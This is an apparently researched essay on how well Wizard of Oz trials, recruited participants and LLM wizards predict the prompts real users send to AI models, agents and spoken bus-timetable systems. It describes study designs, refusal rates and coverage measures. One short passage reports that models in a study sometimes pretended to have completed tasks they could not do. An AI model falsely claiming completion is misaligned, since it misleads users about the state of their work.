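It is better to keep the suspicious participants' transcripts than to discard them. They still count towards coverage, because a request is worth knowing about even if the person who typed it doubted they were talking to a machine. For prevalence, the researchers can report the figures with and without them. Neither figure is quite right, since suspicious participants may have held something back, but a large gap between the two would suggest that suspicion is related to what people ask.

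### What people would rather not tell a person

The studies so far suggest that belief affects style and effort more than the substance of ordinary requests. It may matter more for sensitive topics, because a person can be shocked or disapproving. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, tested this with 239 adults recruited through Craigslist. An animated woman on a screen interviewed each of them aloud about their mental health. She began with easy questions about where they were from, went on to symptoms such as trouble sleeping, and ended with cheerful questions about what they were proud of.

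The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was an artificial intelligence. They told others that she was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what she said. Regardless of what participants were told, either a program or a human wizard ran the interview. The wizards chose from a fixed library of questions and reactions, and the researchers discarded 21 sessions in which a wizard had found out what the participant believed.

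Participants who believed that a computer was interviewing them reported less fear of being judged, with an average score of 16.5 against 18.6. They also scored lower on a questionnaire measuring how far people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human or a computer actually ran the interview made no significant difference to either score. This suggests that the human operator in a Wizard of Oz trial doesn't make people more guarded, as long as they don't know about the operator.

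The effects were modest, however. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, close to the 0.37 it reports for impression management. The scores also come from questionnaires, which record how participants felt about opening up rather than what they revealed. USC, the university where Lucas led this research, says people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was involved in the conversation. The questionnaire scores are consistent with that claim but can't establish it. One participant who believed that people were listening did tell the researchers afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

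Many participants did not accept the label, or did not take it in. At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether a computer or a human had controlled the interviewer, and excluded those whose answer contradicted what the experimenters had told them. By subtraction, this removed about 64 of the 218 people left after the 21 discarded sessions, or 29 per cent. Some may not have been paying attention, but a developer shouldn't assume that everyone who reads a cover story will believe it.

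Other evidence on disclosure is mixed. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler (1996), which found that people reveal more in assessments given by computer than in traditional ones, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The ratings of the Little Ice chats suggest the opposite. *Replika in the Metaverse* summarises an experiment by Ho and colleagues, which found that 98 people benefited as much from confiding in what they believed was a chatbot as from confiding in a person. However, people could benefit equally even if they confided different amounts.

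These results may conflict less than they appear to. Believing that the listener is a machine can reduce both the fear of being judged and the wish to be known or liked. In a health interview, the interviewer asks directly about embarrassing things, so fear of judgment is the main obstacle to answering openly. Small talk with Little Ice doesn't require anyone to confess anything, and people who don't want to be friends with a bot will tell it little. Someone asking an AI system about a rash or a hidden debt is probably more like the patient in a health interview, because she has to reveal something to get an answer.

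If participants suspect that a human is answering them, a trial will probably record too few sensitive prompts. The size of the error depends on who becomes suspicious. Suppose a quarter of participants do and keep all their sensitive requests to themselves. If suspicion is unrelated to having such a request, the trial will still record three-quarters of the true rate, which is accurate enough for most planning. But people with something to hide have more reason to wonder who is reading. If one participant in a hundred would ask how to conceal a theft, and nine in ten of those suspect a human and don't ask, the trial will record one in a thousand.

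Even when a cover story convinces participants that a machine is answering, they may hold back because they know that researchers will read the transcript. Being unobserved at the time does seem to help. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. They answer more honestly than when they tell the interviewer, though they know that someone will eventually open the envelope. A real user may feel she has more privacy than these respondents if she is alone with her phone at night, or less if she thinks the company reads her chats. To interpret an absence of sensitive prompts, researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards who they thought was answering and who they thought would read the conversation.

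## How a hidden human differs from the model

A participant who believes the cover story can still produce a misleading transcript if the wizard's replies are unlike the model's. Every prompt after the first is partly a response to earlier replies. People rephrase after an error, ask for more after a good answer, and may try another wording after a refusal. A wizard who is slower than the model, knows less, understands more or refuses different things will draw different prompts from the same person.

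In an invented example, a woman opens a trial version of a household assistant and types "my dad died and I need to get into his email". The wizard has instructions not to help people break into accounts. He isn't sure whether this counts, and after a minute he writes that he can't help with other people's accounts. "I'm his executor," she answers, "I have the paperwork right here." The wizard gives in and suggests she write to the email provider.

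Now suppose the model receives the same first message. Within seconds it describes how to ask a provider for access to a dead person's account and lists the documents she will need. She types "ok thanks, what about his bank?" and the model explains how to notify the bank.

A developer reading the wizard's transcript would learn that people respond to a refusal by claiming an authority the system can't check, and might build a safeguard for such claims. From the model's transcript, the developer would learn that people settling an estate ask about email and then about money. The woman wanted the same things in both conversations, but the wizard's refusal kept her from asking about the bank.

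Such differences add up over a conversation. Suppose each of the wizard's replies has an 80% chance of being the kind the model would have given, independent of the earlier replies. After three replies, about half of the conversations (0.8³ = 0.51) will still be on the course they would have taken with the model.

### What people write after a reply

An unrealistic wizard can distort the prompts users write after seeing its replies, and such follow-up prompts seem to be common in real conversations with language models. In *MonitrLLM*, a 2026 pilot in which participants reported on their own conversations, 61.5 per cent of conversations had at least one. The share was 80 per cent for coding and debugging but only 30.8 per cent for brainstorming, so an unrealistic wizard would probably do more damage to a trial of a coding assistant than to one of a brainstorming tool.

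Participants reported a failure in 30 per cent of the conversations with follow-ups and 12 per cent of those without. The paper concludes that long conversations are a sign of difficulty. That conclusion is a little too strong, since 70 per cent of the conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. But if errors cause some of the follow-ups, a wizard who makes fewer errors than the model will see fewer follow-ups.

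Users' next messages also seem to depend on the kind of reply they get. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined these messages in WildChat and in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly. When users responded to a claim or recommendation that they could check, 28.7 per cent of their messages asked for grounds or disputed it. Among people seeking information, refusals were associated more with disputes than with requests for evidence. Among people who wanted technical help, expressions of uncertainty were associated more with requests for evidence than with disputes. The replies were not assigned at random, so these associations may not be causal. For example, a contentious question could lead to both a refusal and an argument.

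Users sometimes repeat a request almost unchanged. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with the word "Best" added. Another user asked for twenty summer-camp themes, then twice asked for twenty more. A human wizard would take a long time to write sixty themes, and even a participant who suspected nothing might give up after the first twenty.

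Models also fail in ways that human wizards probably wouldn't think to imitate. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes five ways models in WildChat responded to requests beyond their abilities. They refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, pretended to have complied, or attempted the task without mentioning any limits. A user who is falsely told that a file is ready will ask where it is, but that question won't come up in a trial where a conscientious wizard admits to being unable to make files.

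### Medical professionals posing as a chatbot

The most direct comparison of hidden humans with a model is *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024), a study conducted at a walk-in clinic in the Toronto area in the summer of 2023. The researchers told 33 patients that a chatbot would ask about their symptoms and medical history before they saw the doctor. They randomly assigned 16 patients to GPT-4 and 17 to one of two medically qualified wizards. GPT-4 and the wizards worked from the same script, with fifteen questions and instructions to ask one at a time, follow up on vague answers and avoid giving medical advice.

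The researchers also made the two conditions similar in speed. A wizard copied each patient's message into GPT-4 and pasted the reply back into the chat, which took about as long as typing an answer. This rules out delay as an explanation for any difference between the groups, but patients also got slower replies from GPT-4 than they would have in a released product.

Patients gave the wizards and GPT-4 similar ratings for understanding answers, asking relevant questions and being engaging. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study had so few patients that it could have missed a moderate one.

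The wizards asked more follow-up questions than GPT-4. They followed up on symptoms in all 17 of their conversations, while GPT-4 did so in none of its 16. On medication, the wizards followed up in 12 conversations and GPT-4 in one. The paper gives overall averages of 3.0 follow-up questions per patient for the wizards and 0.4 for GPT-4, but its count of utterances works out to 3.4 and 1.3. GPT-4 thanked patients so often that some found it insincere. One patient, thanked for being honest, wondered, "Am I hiding that I'm an alcoholic?" GPT-4 also explained why it was asking a question more often than the wizards did.

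In at least one case, the way GPT-4 asked a question clearly affected the answer. It asked a patient with three symptoms to rate the severity of all of them at once, and the patient replied with a single number, so nobody could tell which symptom the number described. A wizard whose patient had several complaints asked about them one at a time.

Li and colleagues compared the patients' messages only by number and length. Patients sent the wizards nearly three more messages on average than they sent GPT-4, mostly because the wizards had asked more questions. They typed only about ten more words in total, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers sorted the content of the wizards' and GPT-4's messages into categories but did not do the same for the patients' messages. A developer therefore can't learn from the study whether patients brought up different complaints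 or disclosed different things.

The study also tests an unusual kind of chatbot, one that asks the questions. The patients mostly answered, whereas users of a general assistant decide what to ask next. Patients also did not always write fuller messages when the wizard was capable. One patient in the wizard group kept answers short in case the chatbot couldn't take in the details, and said, "maybe I was holding back".

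### A human assistant in plain view

*Beyond Prompts* (2024) looks more closely at what users wrote or said, but its human assistants were not hidden. Eight people worked in four pairs, each with a user and an assistant. Each user did the same task with GPT-4 and with the human assistant, for up to fifteen minutes each time. Two pairs had tasks with fairly simple criteria, such as choosing a present, and two had tasks with more complex criteria, such as learning web development.

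With a human assistant, users explained what was wrong with a suggestion, interrupted to ask about things they didn't understand, volunteered background and asked for the assistant's own opinion. With GPT-4, they tended to ignore the suggestions they disliked and pursue the ones they liked. The paper attributes this difference partly to the replies, because GPT-4 produced long lists and rarely asked anything, while the human assistants offered a few ideas at a time and asked questions about them. A wizard who suggests two presents and asks what the user's sister enjoys would presumably learn more about her than a model that lists fifteen.

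This is a weak test of fidelity, because several things changed at once. Users knew which partner was human, and they could speak to the human assistant but typed to GPT-4. Each user also did the same task twice, so they could carry ideas from one conversation into the next. The study had only four users, and the paper presents its findings as initial results.

When the assistants consulted GPT-4, they passed on only the parts they thought the user needed. The same could happen in trials where the wizard uses AI. In *PAPEL* (2026), a graduate student posed as an AI assistant for parents teaching English to young children, and could look things up with AI tools during the session. Such a wizard may have as much information as a model, but still decides what the participant reads.

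### Language models as wizards

Researchers can also let a language model write the replies. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a specialised chatbot that persuades people to do something good for society. They wanted to learn how people would respond to such a chatbot before anyone built it.

The LLM wizards first talked to simulated participants, which were also GPT-4. The researchers generated 131 conversations of 25 messages each. They varied both sides' personal backgrounds, how detailed the wizard's instructions were, whether the wizard admitted to being a bot, and the wizard's temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Some wizards just chatted, while others discussed or promoted electric cars, green household electrification or donating to charity.

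Software then scored the messages for toxicity, tone, repetition and readability. The wizards were polite to everyone, but they repeated themselves more as the conversation went on. The similarity between a wizard's successive messages, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.53 in the first third of the conversation to 0.66 in the last third. Their messages also became harder to read, and at the highest temperature many were close to unreadable.

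Fang and colleagues chose the settings that had worked best and recruited 56 people in the United States who had driving licences but no electric car. The wizard, under the name "Jamie", tried to persuade them to get one. It concealed that it was a bot, but many participants guessed because it typed faster than a person could. They still rated the conversations highly, and the wizard repeated itself less than it had with the simulated participants.

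Two experts read 25 conversations from each stage and found problems the software had missed. With real people, the wizard kept pressing those who had clearly said they didn't want an electric car, and never suggested a compromise such as leasing one. It assumed people could charge a car at home overnight and had no money worries. In one of the simulated conversations, the wizard and the participant swapped roles, and the wizard began to explain why it couldn't afford a car.

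The simulated participants may have been too agreeable to expose the pushiness, since a wizard has little need to badger someone who is already enthusiastic. Their messages had an average tone of 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.26 for the real people, although the simulated conversations also covered other topics.

From this experience, the researchers propose a sequence of tests:

1. Run many conversations between the LLM wizard and simulated participants, so that any harmful messages reach no one.
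2. Find the wizard's failures and correct them.
3. Hold a smaller pilot with real people, and compare it with the simulated conversations to see what those got wrong.
4. Correct the wizard again, then begin the large trial.

This is a sensible way to avoid upsetting participants, but it leaves largely untested whether they wrote what they would have written to the finished chatbot, or to a human wizard playing the same part. The evaluation covered whether the wizard's messages were safe, readable and appropriate.

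An LLM wizard solves some of the human wizard's problems. It replies quickly and fluently, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a developer could run enough of them to catch some of the rarer kinds of prompt. It would also reduce the variation that comes from using different human wizards.

An LLM playing the wizard has its own refusals, style and errors. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to simulate a planned assistant for nurses, and the model refuses to discuss large doses of morphine. In the transcripts, nurses will respond by insisting that they are nurses. If the finished assistant answers the question, its users will instead go on to ask about the next patient. The company can tell the model when to refuse, but it has to check that the model follows those instructions.

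The wizard should match the system the company plans to release most closely when it is that system's immediate predecessor. The match will be poorer for a new kind of product, for which the company also has the least other evidence. A developer cannot assume that today's models share the faults Fang and colleagues found in GPT-4 in 2023, so each new wizard needs its own checks.

### When the system acts

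An agent, which carries out tasks with software as well as answering questions, is harder to imitate. Users respond to both its actions and its writing, so the wizard has to get both right.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, simulated an agent that operates websites. The 20 participants worked at a large technology company and had used such agents or at least seen or read about them. Participants used the simulated agent to book a holiday rental or shop online. Each typed commands into a chat window and watched the web page as a researcher in another room controlled the mouse and keyboard.

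The researchers planned some of the agent's failures. In one task it got stuck in a loop because the site didn't offer the option the user wanted, and in another it picked the wrong option. Many participants pressed the interrupt button when something went wrong, commonly to give a new command. When the agent couldn't find a product in yellow, one participant wanted to tell it to forget the colour and move on. Another said they would state a goal first and get more specific only if that didn't work. A wizard who did everything perfectly would have given participants little reason to write such corrections.

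Because the researchers chose the errors, the number of interruptions doesn't predict how often users will interrupt a released agent. Participants also watched the screen, but several said they wouldn't watch closely in everyday use. If a user comes back from lunch to find that the agent has bought the wrong shoes, it is too late to type "stop", so she will ask it to cancel the order. A trial in which everyone watches may never record that request.

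Released agents also give users more to respond to than this wizard did. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes two. Manus summarises its planned steps, logs every action and lets the user take control of its computer. Operator also lets the user take over, then asks them to record what they changed before it continues. Users can therefore object to a planned step or explain what they did while in control. In Cheng's trial, participants could stop the agent but could only imagine taking over from it. A human wizard would struggle to write a plan and log every click while also operating the computer.

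Other recent trials split the wizard's work between people and equipment differently. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an experimenter steered a simulated spacecraft with the participants while speaking to them through a voice changer. The same person played the agent for every team to keep its behaviour consistent. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizards watched designers at work and typed messages that software read aloud.

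When an agent speaks without being asked, its timing also affects what users write. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher watched 14 people's screens as they explored a dashboard, listened to them think aloud, and decided when the supposed AI assistant should send a message. A human who hears someone hesitate may answer a question before the person types it, so the question never appears in the transcript. With a model that times its messages less well, the person might type the question, or ask the assistant to be quiet.

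A developer can avoid some of these problems by replacing the wizard with a working prototype. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) built a tool for designing different versions of an agent for a website and running them in a browser. They tested it with 14 people to learn what support designers of such prototypes need. They did not compare the commands people give a prototype with those they give a wizard, but a tool like this would make that comparison much easier.

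### First prompts and prompts after a refusal

How closely the wizard imitates the model matters least for a participant's first prompt, because the participant writes it before seeing any replies. The description of the system and the look of the screen can still influence it. This applies only to the first conversation. By their second scenario, participants in Labat's customer-service trial had already learned something about how the bots behaved. A developer who doubts the wizard's realism should analyse each participant's very first prompt separately and give it more weight.

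How closely the hidden human imitates the model probably matters most after a refusal, at least for a developer preparing safeguards. The user may accept the refusal, argue, disguise the request or leave. Their choice may depend on whether the refusal was curt or apologetic, whether it gave a reason, and whether it seemed to be a mistake. In the programming conversations in WildChat, some users insisted that the model could do what it had declined to do, and others changed their request to something it could do.

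The frequency of refusals matters as well as their wording. The share of second prompts that are of kind x is

P(x) = Σ P(r) × P(x | r),

where the sum runs over the kinds of reply r, P(r) is how often the user receives that kind, and P(x | r) is how often a user who receives it then sends x. Suppose half of the people who receive a refusal reword their request, and nobody else does. If the wizard refuses ten first requests in a hundred, the trial will record five reworded requests. If the released model refuses two, its users will send one.

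Once the model exists, the developer can correct this error by counting how often the model refuses the first prompts from the trial and using that rate in place of the wizard's. The correction works only if people react to the model's refusals as they did to the wizard's, so the wizard should use the refusal wording planned for the product from the start.

A realistic trial will contain few refusals to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of replies in LMSYS, a public collection of conversations with many chatbots, and fewer than 1 per cent in WildChat. At 1 per cent, 150 conversations with six replies each would contain about nine refusals. Experimenters can instruct the wizard to refuse more often, as long as they correct for this when estimating prevalence.

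The same paper finds that users tend to give feedback after an unsatisfactory answer rather than after a refusal. Poor answers may therefore account for more of the follow-up prompts than refusals do. But silence after a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the user accepted it, because they may have gone elsewhere. Stored conversations don't show whether a user gave up or got what they wanted, but experimenters can ask the user after a trial.

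## Recruited participants compared with real users

Transcripts from a Wizard of Oz trial can mislead a developer even if every participant believes they are talking to a machine and the wizard replies just as the model would. Participants take part because a researcher asked or paid them to, so they may differ from the product's later users. Even people who would later use the product may ask for different things when someone else has chosen the task.

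The best evidence for comparing recruited participants with real users comes from systems without a wizard. When both groups use the same working system, a consistent difference in what they say must come from the people or their situation. If researchers instead compared a wizard's transcripts with a product's logs, they couldn't tell whether the participants or the wizard had caused the difference.

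The clearest comparisons involve spoken information services for bus passengers, from long before LLMs. The software often misrecognized callers' speech, so the figures don't apply to a typed chatbot, though some of the reasons behind them may.

### What bus passengers ask first

Carnegie Mellon University's Let's Go system gave out bus times by telephone in Pittsburgh. It answered the transit authority's enquiry line in the evenings and at night, when no human operators were on duty. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared 200 calls from the public with 102 calls by 39 people they had recruited at the University of Pittsburgh.

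Ai and colleagues wanted their laboratory test to be typical, so they first reviewed fifteen studies of spoken systems. Researchers had mostly recruited students or colleagues, brought them into a quiet room, given them fixed tasks and paid them for taking part. Only one study had used a market research company to find likely users. Ai and colleagues followed the majority. They gave each recruit three journeys to ask about, each with a departure place, a destination and a time restriction. They showed the places on maps and the times as pictures to avoid influencing the recruits' wording.

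Recruits took more turns than the public and used more words per turn. They completed 80.7 per cent of their tasks, and the public completed 67 per cent. These rates are automatic estimates that count a call as complete if the system collected enough information to search its database and reported a result, even if it had misheard the destination. Members of the public interrupted the system and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues suggest that recruits were more patient and tried harder.

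The callers' first words matter more for predicting prompts. Let's Go opened by asking "What can I do for you?" Most members of the public answered with a bus route number, while recruits often started with a departure place or destination from their scenario. In the paper's sample call, a recruit says "I need to get from Fifth and Bigelow", then asks to reach the airport at seven in the evening, and the system tells the recruit about the 28X. A regular passenger who wanted that bus could say "28X". Many members of the public already knew their route and only wanted to know when the bus would come.

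Recruits and real users differed in what they wanted as well as in how they phrased it. A developer who had only the recruits' calls might have built a journey planner for people who mostly needed a timetable. The maps kept recruits from copying the experimenters' phrases, but the experimenters still decided what the recruits would ask about. A wizard's replies can influence a participant's first prompt less than any later one, but an assigned task can influence it a great deal.

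Coarse categories can hide differences between recruits' calls and real users' calls. Ai and colleagues found no significant difference in how much of the callers' speech provided information, and concluded that the two sets of calls had a similar structure. But "28X" and "from Fifth and Bigelow" both count as providing information. The recruits' calls might be good enough for teaching a system when to confirm an answer, but a poor guide to which question it should ask first.

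The study can't separate the effect of who the callers were from the effect of their circumstances. The recruits were on a land line in a quiet room, while some of the public may have been calling from the street, worried about missing a bus. Twenty per cent of the public's opening utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2 per cent of the recruits'. Since the recruits came from a university in the city that Let's Go served, some of them may have been regular bus passengers who would have given a route number if they had been calling about their own bus.

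Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006), in *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, had already compared usability tests of another spoken bus timetable with 30 months of real use. They found large, highly significant differences in requests for help, interruptions and requests to repeat something. Explicit requests to quit also differed widely, at 65 per cent against 3 per cent. People's initial use of the system differed significantly from their later use, so a short trial could mislead a developer about later use even if it recruited the right people.

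### When the best system in the test is not the best in use

Differences like these can lead a developer to release the wrong system. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues describe a contest in which four teams provided systems for the Pittsburgh bus line. In the controlled test, researchers from the participating sites called each system and asked about assigned journeys. The organisers then connected the three most stable systems to the public line for fourteen days each. They judged by hand whether the calls in both tests had succeeded.

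| System | Completed, controlled test | Completed, live test | Word error rate, controlled | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 led the controlled test by almost 15 percentage points but finished 7 points behind System 4 in the live test. Each gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so the change of leader is probably not due to chance. If the transit authority had chosen System 3 based on the controlled test, about seven more callers in every hundred would have failed to get a correct answer.

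Black and colleagues attribute much of the change to speech recognition. System 3 misrecognised far more words from the public than from the researchers. System 4's errors rose less, probably because it asked for one piece of information at a time, which kept the public's answers easier to recognise. The researchers may have spoken much the same way whatever a system asked. Typed prompts avoid speech recognition errors, but chatbot designers must also choose between open and guided questions, and testers who know what the system needs may do well with either.

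The controlled test also missed calls in which the system wrongly told a caller that it had no suitable bus. Systems 3 and 4 never did this in their 158 combined test calls, but with the public it happened in about 18 per cent of System 3's calls and 11 per cent of System 4's. A passenger who hears that her usual bus doesn't run may repeat herself, argue or hang up. A developer with only the controlled calls to these two systems would have had no examples of how callers respond to this error.

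The gap between test callers and the public was probably larger in the contest than it would be with ordinary recruits, because most of the test callers were specialists in spoken dialogue systems and most did not know Pittsburgh. Some of the public's failed calls may also have ended only because the bus arrived and the caller hung up. But the warning applies directly to a company that tests a new assistant on its own engineers, who know how such systems fail and do not need this one.

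### Artificial tasks and the wrong participants

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, argue that much research on systems people control with language has this problem. Researchers need large collections of example requests to train and test such systems, and the cheapest way to get them is often from people who have no use for the system. If the examples don't resemble real requests, a system can improve on them without becoming more useful. Their paper lists five common faults:

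- computer-generated language
- artificial tasks
- participants who are not prospective users
- scripts that put words in participants' mouths
- interfaces that allow only one question

One example is software that answers questions about pictures. Researchers worked on it partly to help blind people, but a widely used collection of over 750,000 questions came from sighted people who were paid to work online and told to "stump" a smart robot. When the VizWiz project later collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves, 21 per cent required reading text in the picture. Many others had no answer because the photograph was blurred or didn't show the right thing. Existing systems did badly on the VizWiz questions, especially those that involved reading.

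This comparison changes the task as well as the people. A sighted person trying to beat a robot might ask something clever about the background, while a blind person may just want to know what is in a tin. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they list are often hard to separate, and they chose their examples to illustrate their argument. The examples show that a study with the wrong participants and the wrong task can miss an important kind of request, but they don't show how much of the error comes from each.

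Simulating the machine with a person doesn't prevent these faults. In MultiWOZ, a large collection of Wizard of Oz dialogues about hotels, restaurants and other bookings, participants followed written scripts. One participant, whose script described a Chinese restaurant in the south of the city, typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would have asked for a "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also allowed at most two attempts to find a suitable place and required participants to finish each booking before starting the next. The transcripts therefore can't show anyone reconsidering a restaurant after seeing the train times.

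De Vries and colleagues still recommend Wizard of Oz trials for collecting data, provided that the participants would benefit from the system and need help with the task. They accept trials in which participants know about the wizard, because they doubt that people in 2020 would mistake a slow human for a machine. They therefore treat the choice of participants and task as more important than whether participants believe they are talking to a machine. This seems sensible for ordinary requests, since the label experiments mostly found differences in style and effort. But the paper doesn't test whether a trial that met its conditions would predict what users later asked.

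*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to measuring how people behave when they take part for fun instead of money. The researchers put a fantasy role-playing game online, in which players talked to characters controlled by a language model. They compared the conversations of about 13,000 unpaid players with earlier ones by 1,052 paid crowdworkers in the same fantasy world. The players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers and "hug" 3.7 times as often, while the crowdworkers talked more about farms and harvests. The researchers concluded that players wanted excitement and that crowdworkers were more willing to discuss dry subjects.

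The crowdworkers and the players differed in more than payment. The crowdworkers wrote to each other, while the players wrote to a program and earned points for staying in character. The players' messages averaged 11.9 words and the crowdworkers' 18.3. At least part of that gap could come from writing to a program, since participants in the label experiments also wrote less when they thought a computer was answering.

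Shuster and colleagues also trained models to pick a player's actual next message from twenty candidates. A model trained on the crowdworkers' conversations was right 80.63 per cent of the time, compared with 83.59 per cent for one trained on the same amount of conversation from players. By this measure the recruits were almost as informative as real users. However, the nineteen wrong messages were chosen at random, so a model could often pick the right one because it fitted the conversation, even without having learned how often players want to stab somebody.

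### Paid users of ChatGPT

A recent study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closest to comparing recruits with an LLM's real users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) gave each recruit a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and paid those who finished $100. They randomly assigned recruits to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics of their own choice. They also studied ordinary users' conversations, and used a language model to detect emotional signs, such as loneliness or a request for support, in both groups.

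Among ordinary users, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that people using voice showed more of them. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, whereas participants in the trial could not choose between voice and text.

Random assignment is a good way to find out how voice affects people, but it can mispredict what people will use a voice product for. A developer who gave a voice assistant to a random half of the recruits might conclude that it attracted no more emotional conversation than text, and then release it to people who choose voice for that kind of conversation.

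The assigned topics clearly affected what participants discussed. Those with personal topics mostly had conversations about emotional support, small talk and advice. Participants who could choose their own topics still had to talk to ChatGPT every day. Most participants did little more than the required minimum, but a few used it far more and showed more emotional signs. Among those who chose their own topics, heavier users spent a larger share of their conversations on small talk.

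Ordinary users were just as uneven. Even among heavy users of voice, most rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. A small trial can easily miss those few. If a developer recruits 40 users at random, the chance of including anyone from a particular 1 per cent of users is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three, and collecting more conversations from the same 40 people doesn't raise it.

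The recruits' rates aren't directly comparable with the ordinary users' rates. Phang and colleagues were studying well-being, and they examined mainly voice users on the platform. They also labelled each ordinary conversation as a whole but labelled the trial conversations message by message, which makes a long conversation more likely to trigger a label by mistake. However, they expect that the assigned tasks and voices reduced emotional use, since most such use is voluntary.

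Another recent study of paid participants lacks even this link to ordinary use. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chatted with language models and then answered questions about the experience. The paper reports an average of 6.6 topics in about ten turns. That is a lot of topics for someone with a problem to solve, and some participants may have been raising topics just to fill the session. The researchers kept only 1,206 of the 1,989 sessions, and they present the opinions as those of this particular group of workers.

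### Own tasks, longer trials and better recruitment

A developer can make a trial more realistic by having participants bring their own tasks. In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes compared assigned and self-chosen tasks at Google. People spent longer on their own tasks but made fewer queries, and of different kinds. They therefore recommend testing with people's own tasks. The study is good evidence that assigned tasks change what people type, but it doesn't show that self-chosen tasks accurately reflect what users will ask, because participants can choose tasks they don't mind a researcher seeing and leave out embarrassing or harmful ones.

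Researchers can also study people in their daily lives. He and Yilmaz logged participants' searching and browsing for five days and had them label the logs with the tasks they had been working on. Participants did whatever they would have done anyway, and the researchers didn't have to guess what each search was for. A developer could do the same with a prototype assistant. Labelling would remind participants that someone would read their prompts, so the developer could ask for labels at the end of the week instead of every evening.

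Turunen found that people's first use of a system differs from their later use, which gives some support for longer trials. These are hard to run with human wizards, so they usually need an LLM wizard or a working prototype. Participants also drop out. Only 981 of the 2,539 people Phang and colleagues recruited completed the study, and those who put up with a month of questionnaires may not be typical. Most of them also did little more than the required minimum, so a longer trial may just collect more conversations held out of obligation. Paying people to keep an assistant on their phones, without requiring them to use it, might produce more natural prompts, though none of these studies tried it.

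The picture questions are the best argument for recruiting from the target group, because sighted crowdworkers were such a poor guide to what blind people would need. But recruiting the right people may not be enough if they are given tasks that aren't their own. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their clinic trial, where the patients had real symptoms and were about to see a doctor. A developer can often do something similar by offering the trial when people need the service. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which people may use at any time and for almost anything.

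None of these studies isolates the effect of payment, because the paid participants also had different tasks, partners or surroundings from the unpaid ones. The Pittsburgh researchers could have helped separate the effect of payment from that of the task by paying half of the recruits to ask about set journeys and the other half to call Let's Go the next time they needed a bus. If the second group had started with route numbers, as the public did, the set journeys would have been a more likely cause of the difference between recruits and the public than the payment.

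### The missing comparison with release logs

No published study appears to have compared the prompts from a Wizard of Oz trial of an LLM product with those users sent after its release. More generally, there doesn't seem to be a direct comparison between recruits' prompts and an LLM's usage logs.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, argue that it is hard to find a substitute for releasing a system and seeing how people use it. Meta had trained its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on crowdworkers' conversations before opening it to the public. Xu and colleagues warn that real users may choose different topics from crowdworkers, and that a system may be less safe with real users. They analysed more than 227,000 public conversations, about a quarter of which they classed as adversarial. But they did not measure how many kinds of request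 were absent from the crowdworkers' conversations, so a developer can't tell from their results how much a trial would have revealed.

The missing study would not be difficult to design. Before release, the researchers would run the trial and write down how they will sort prompts into kinds. After release, they would draw a random sample of users' conversations and mix them with the trial's, so that the people sorting the prompts don't know where each one came from. They could then calculate two figures, the trial's coverage and the share of all prompts that belong to the kinds it had found:

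share of prompts anticipated = Σ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the kinds found in the trial and pᵢ is the prevalence of kind i after release.

These figures can differ greatly. A trial with a coverage of 75 per cent may have anticipated 98 per cent of all prompts if the kinds it missed are rare. That would be an excellent result for someone designing the ordinary features, but someone preparing safeguards would still want to know what was in the remaining 2 per cent. The researchers should also repeat the count after a few months, because a trial that predicts the first week well may do worse once people are used to the product.

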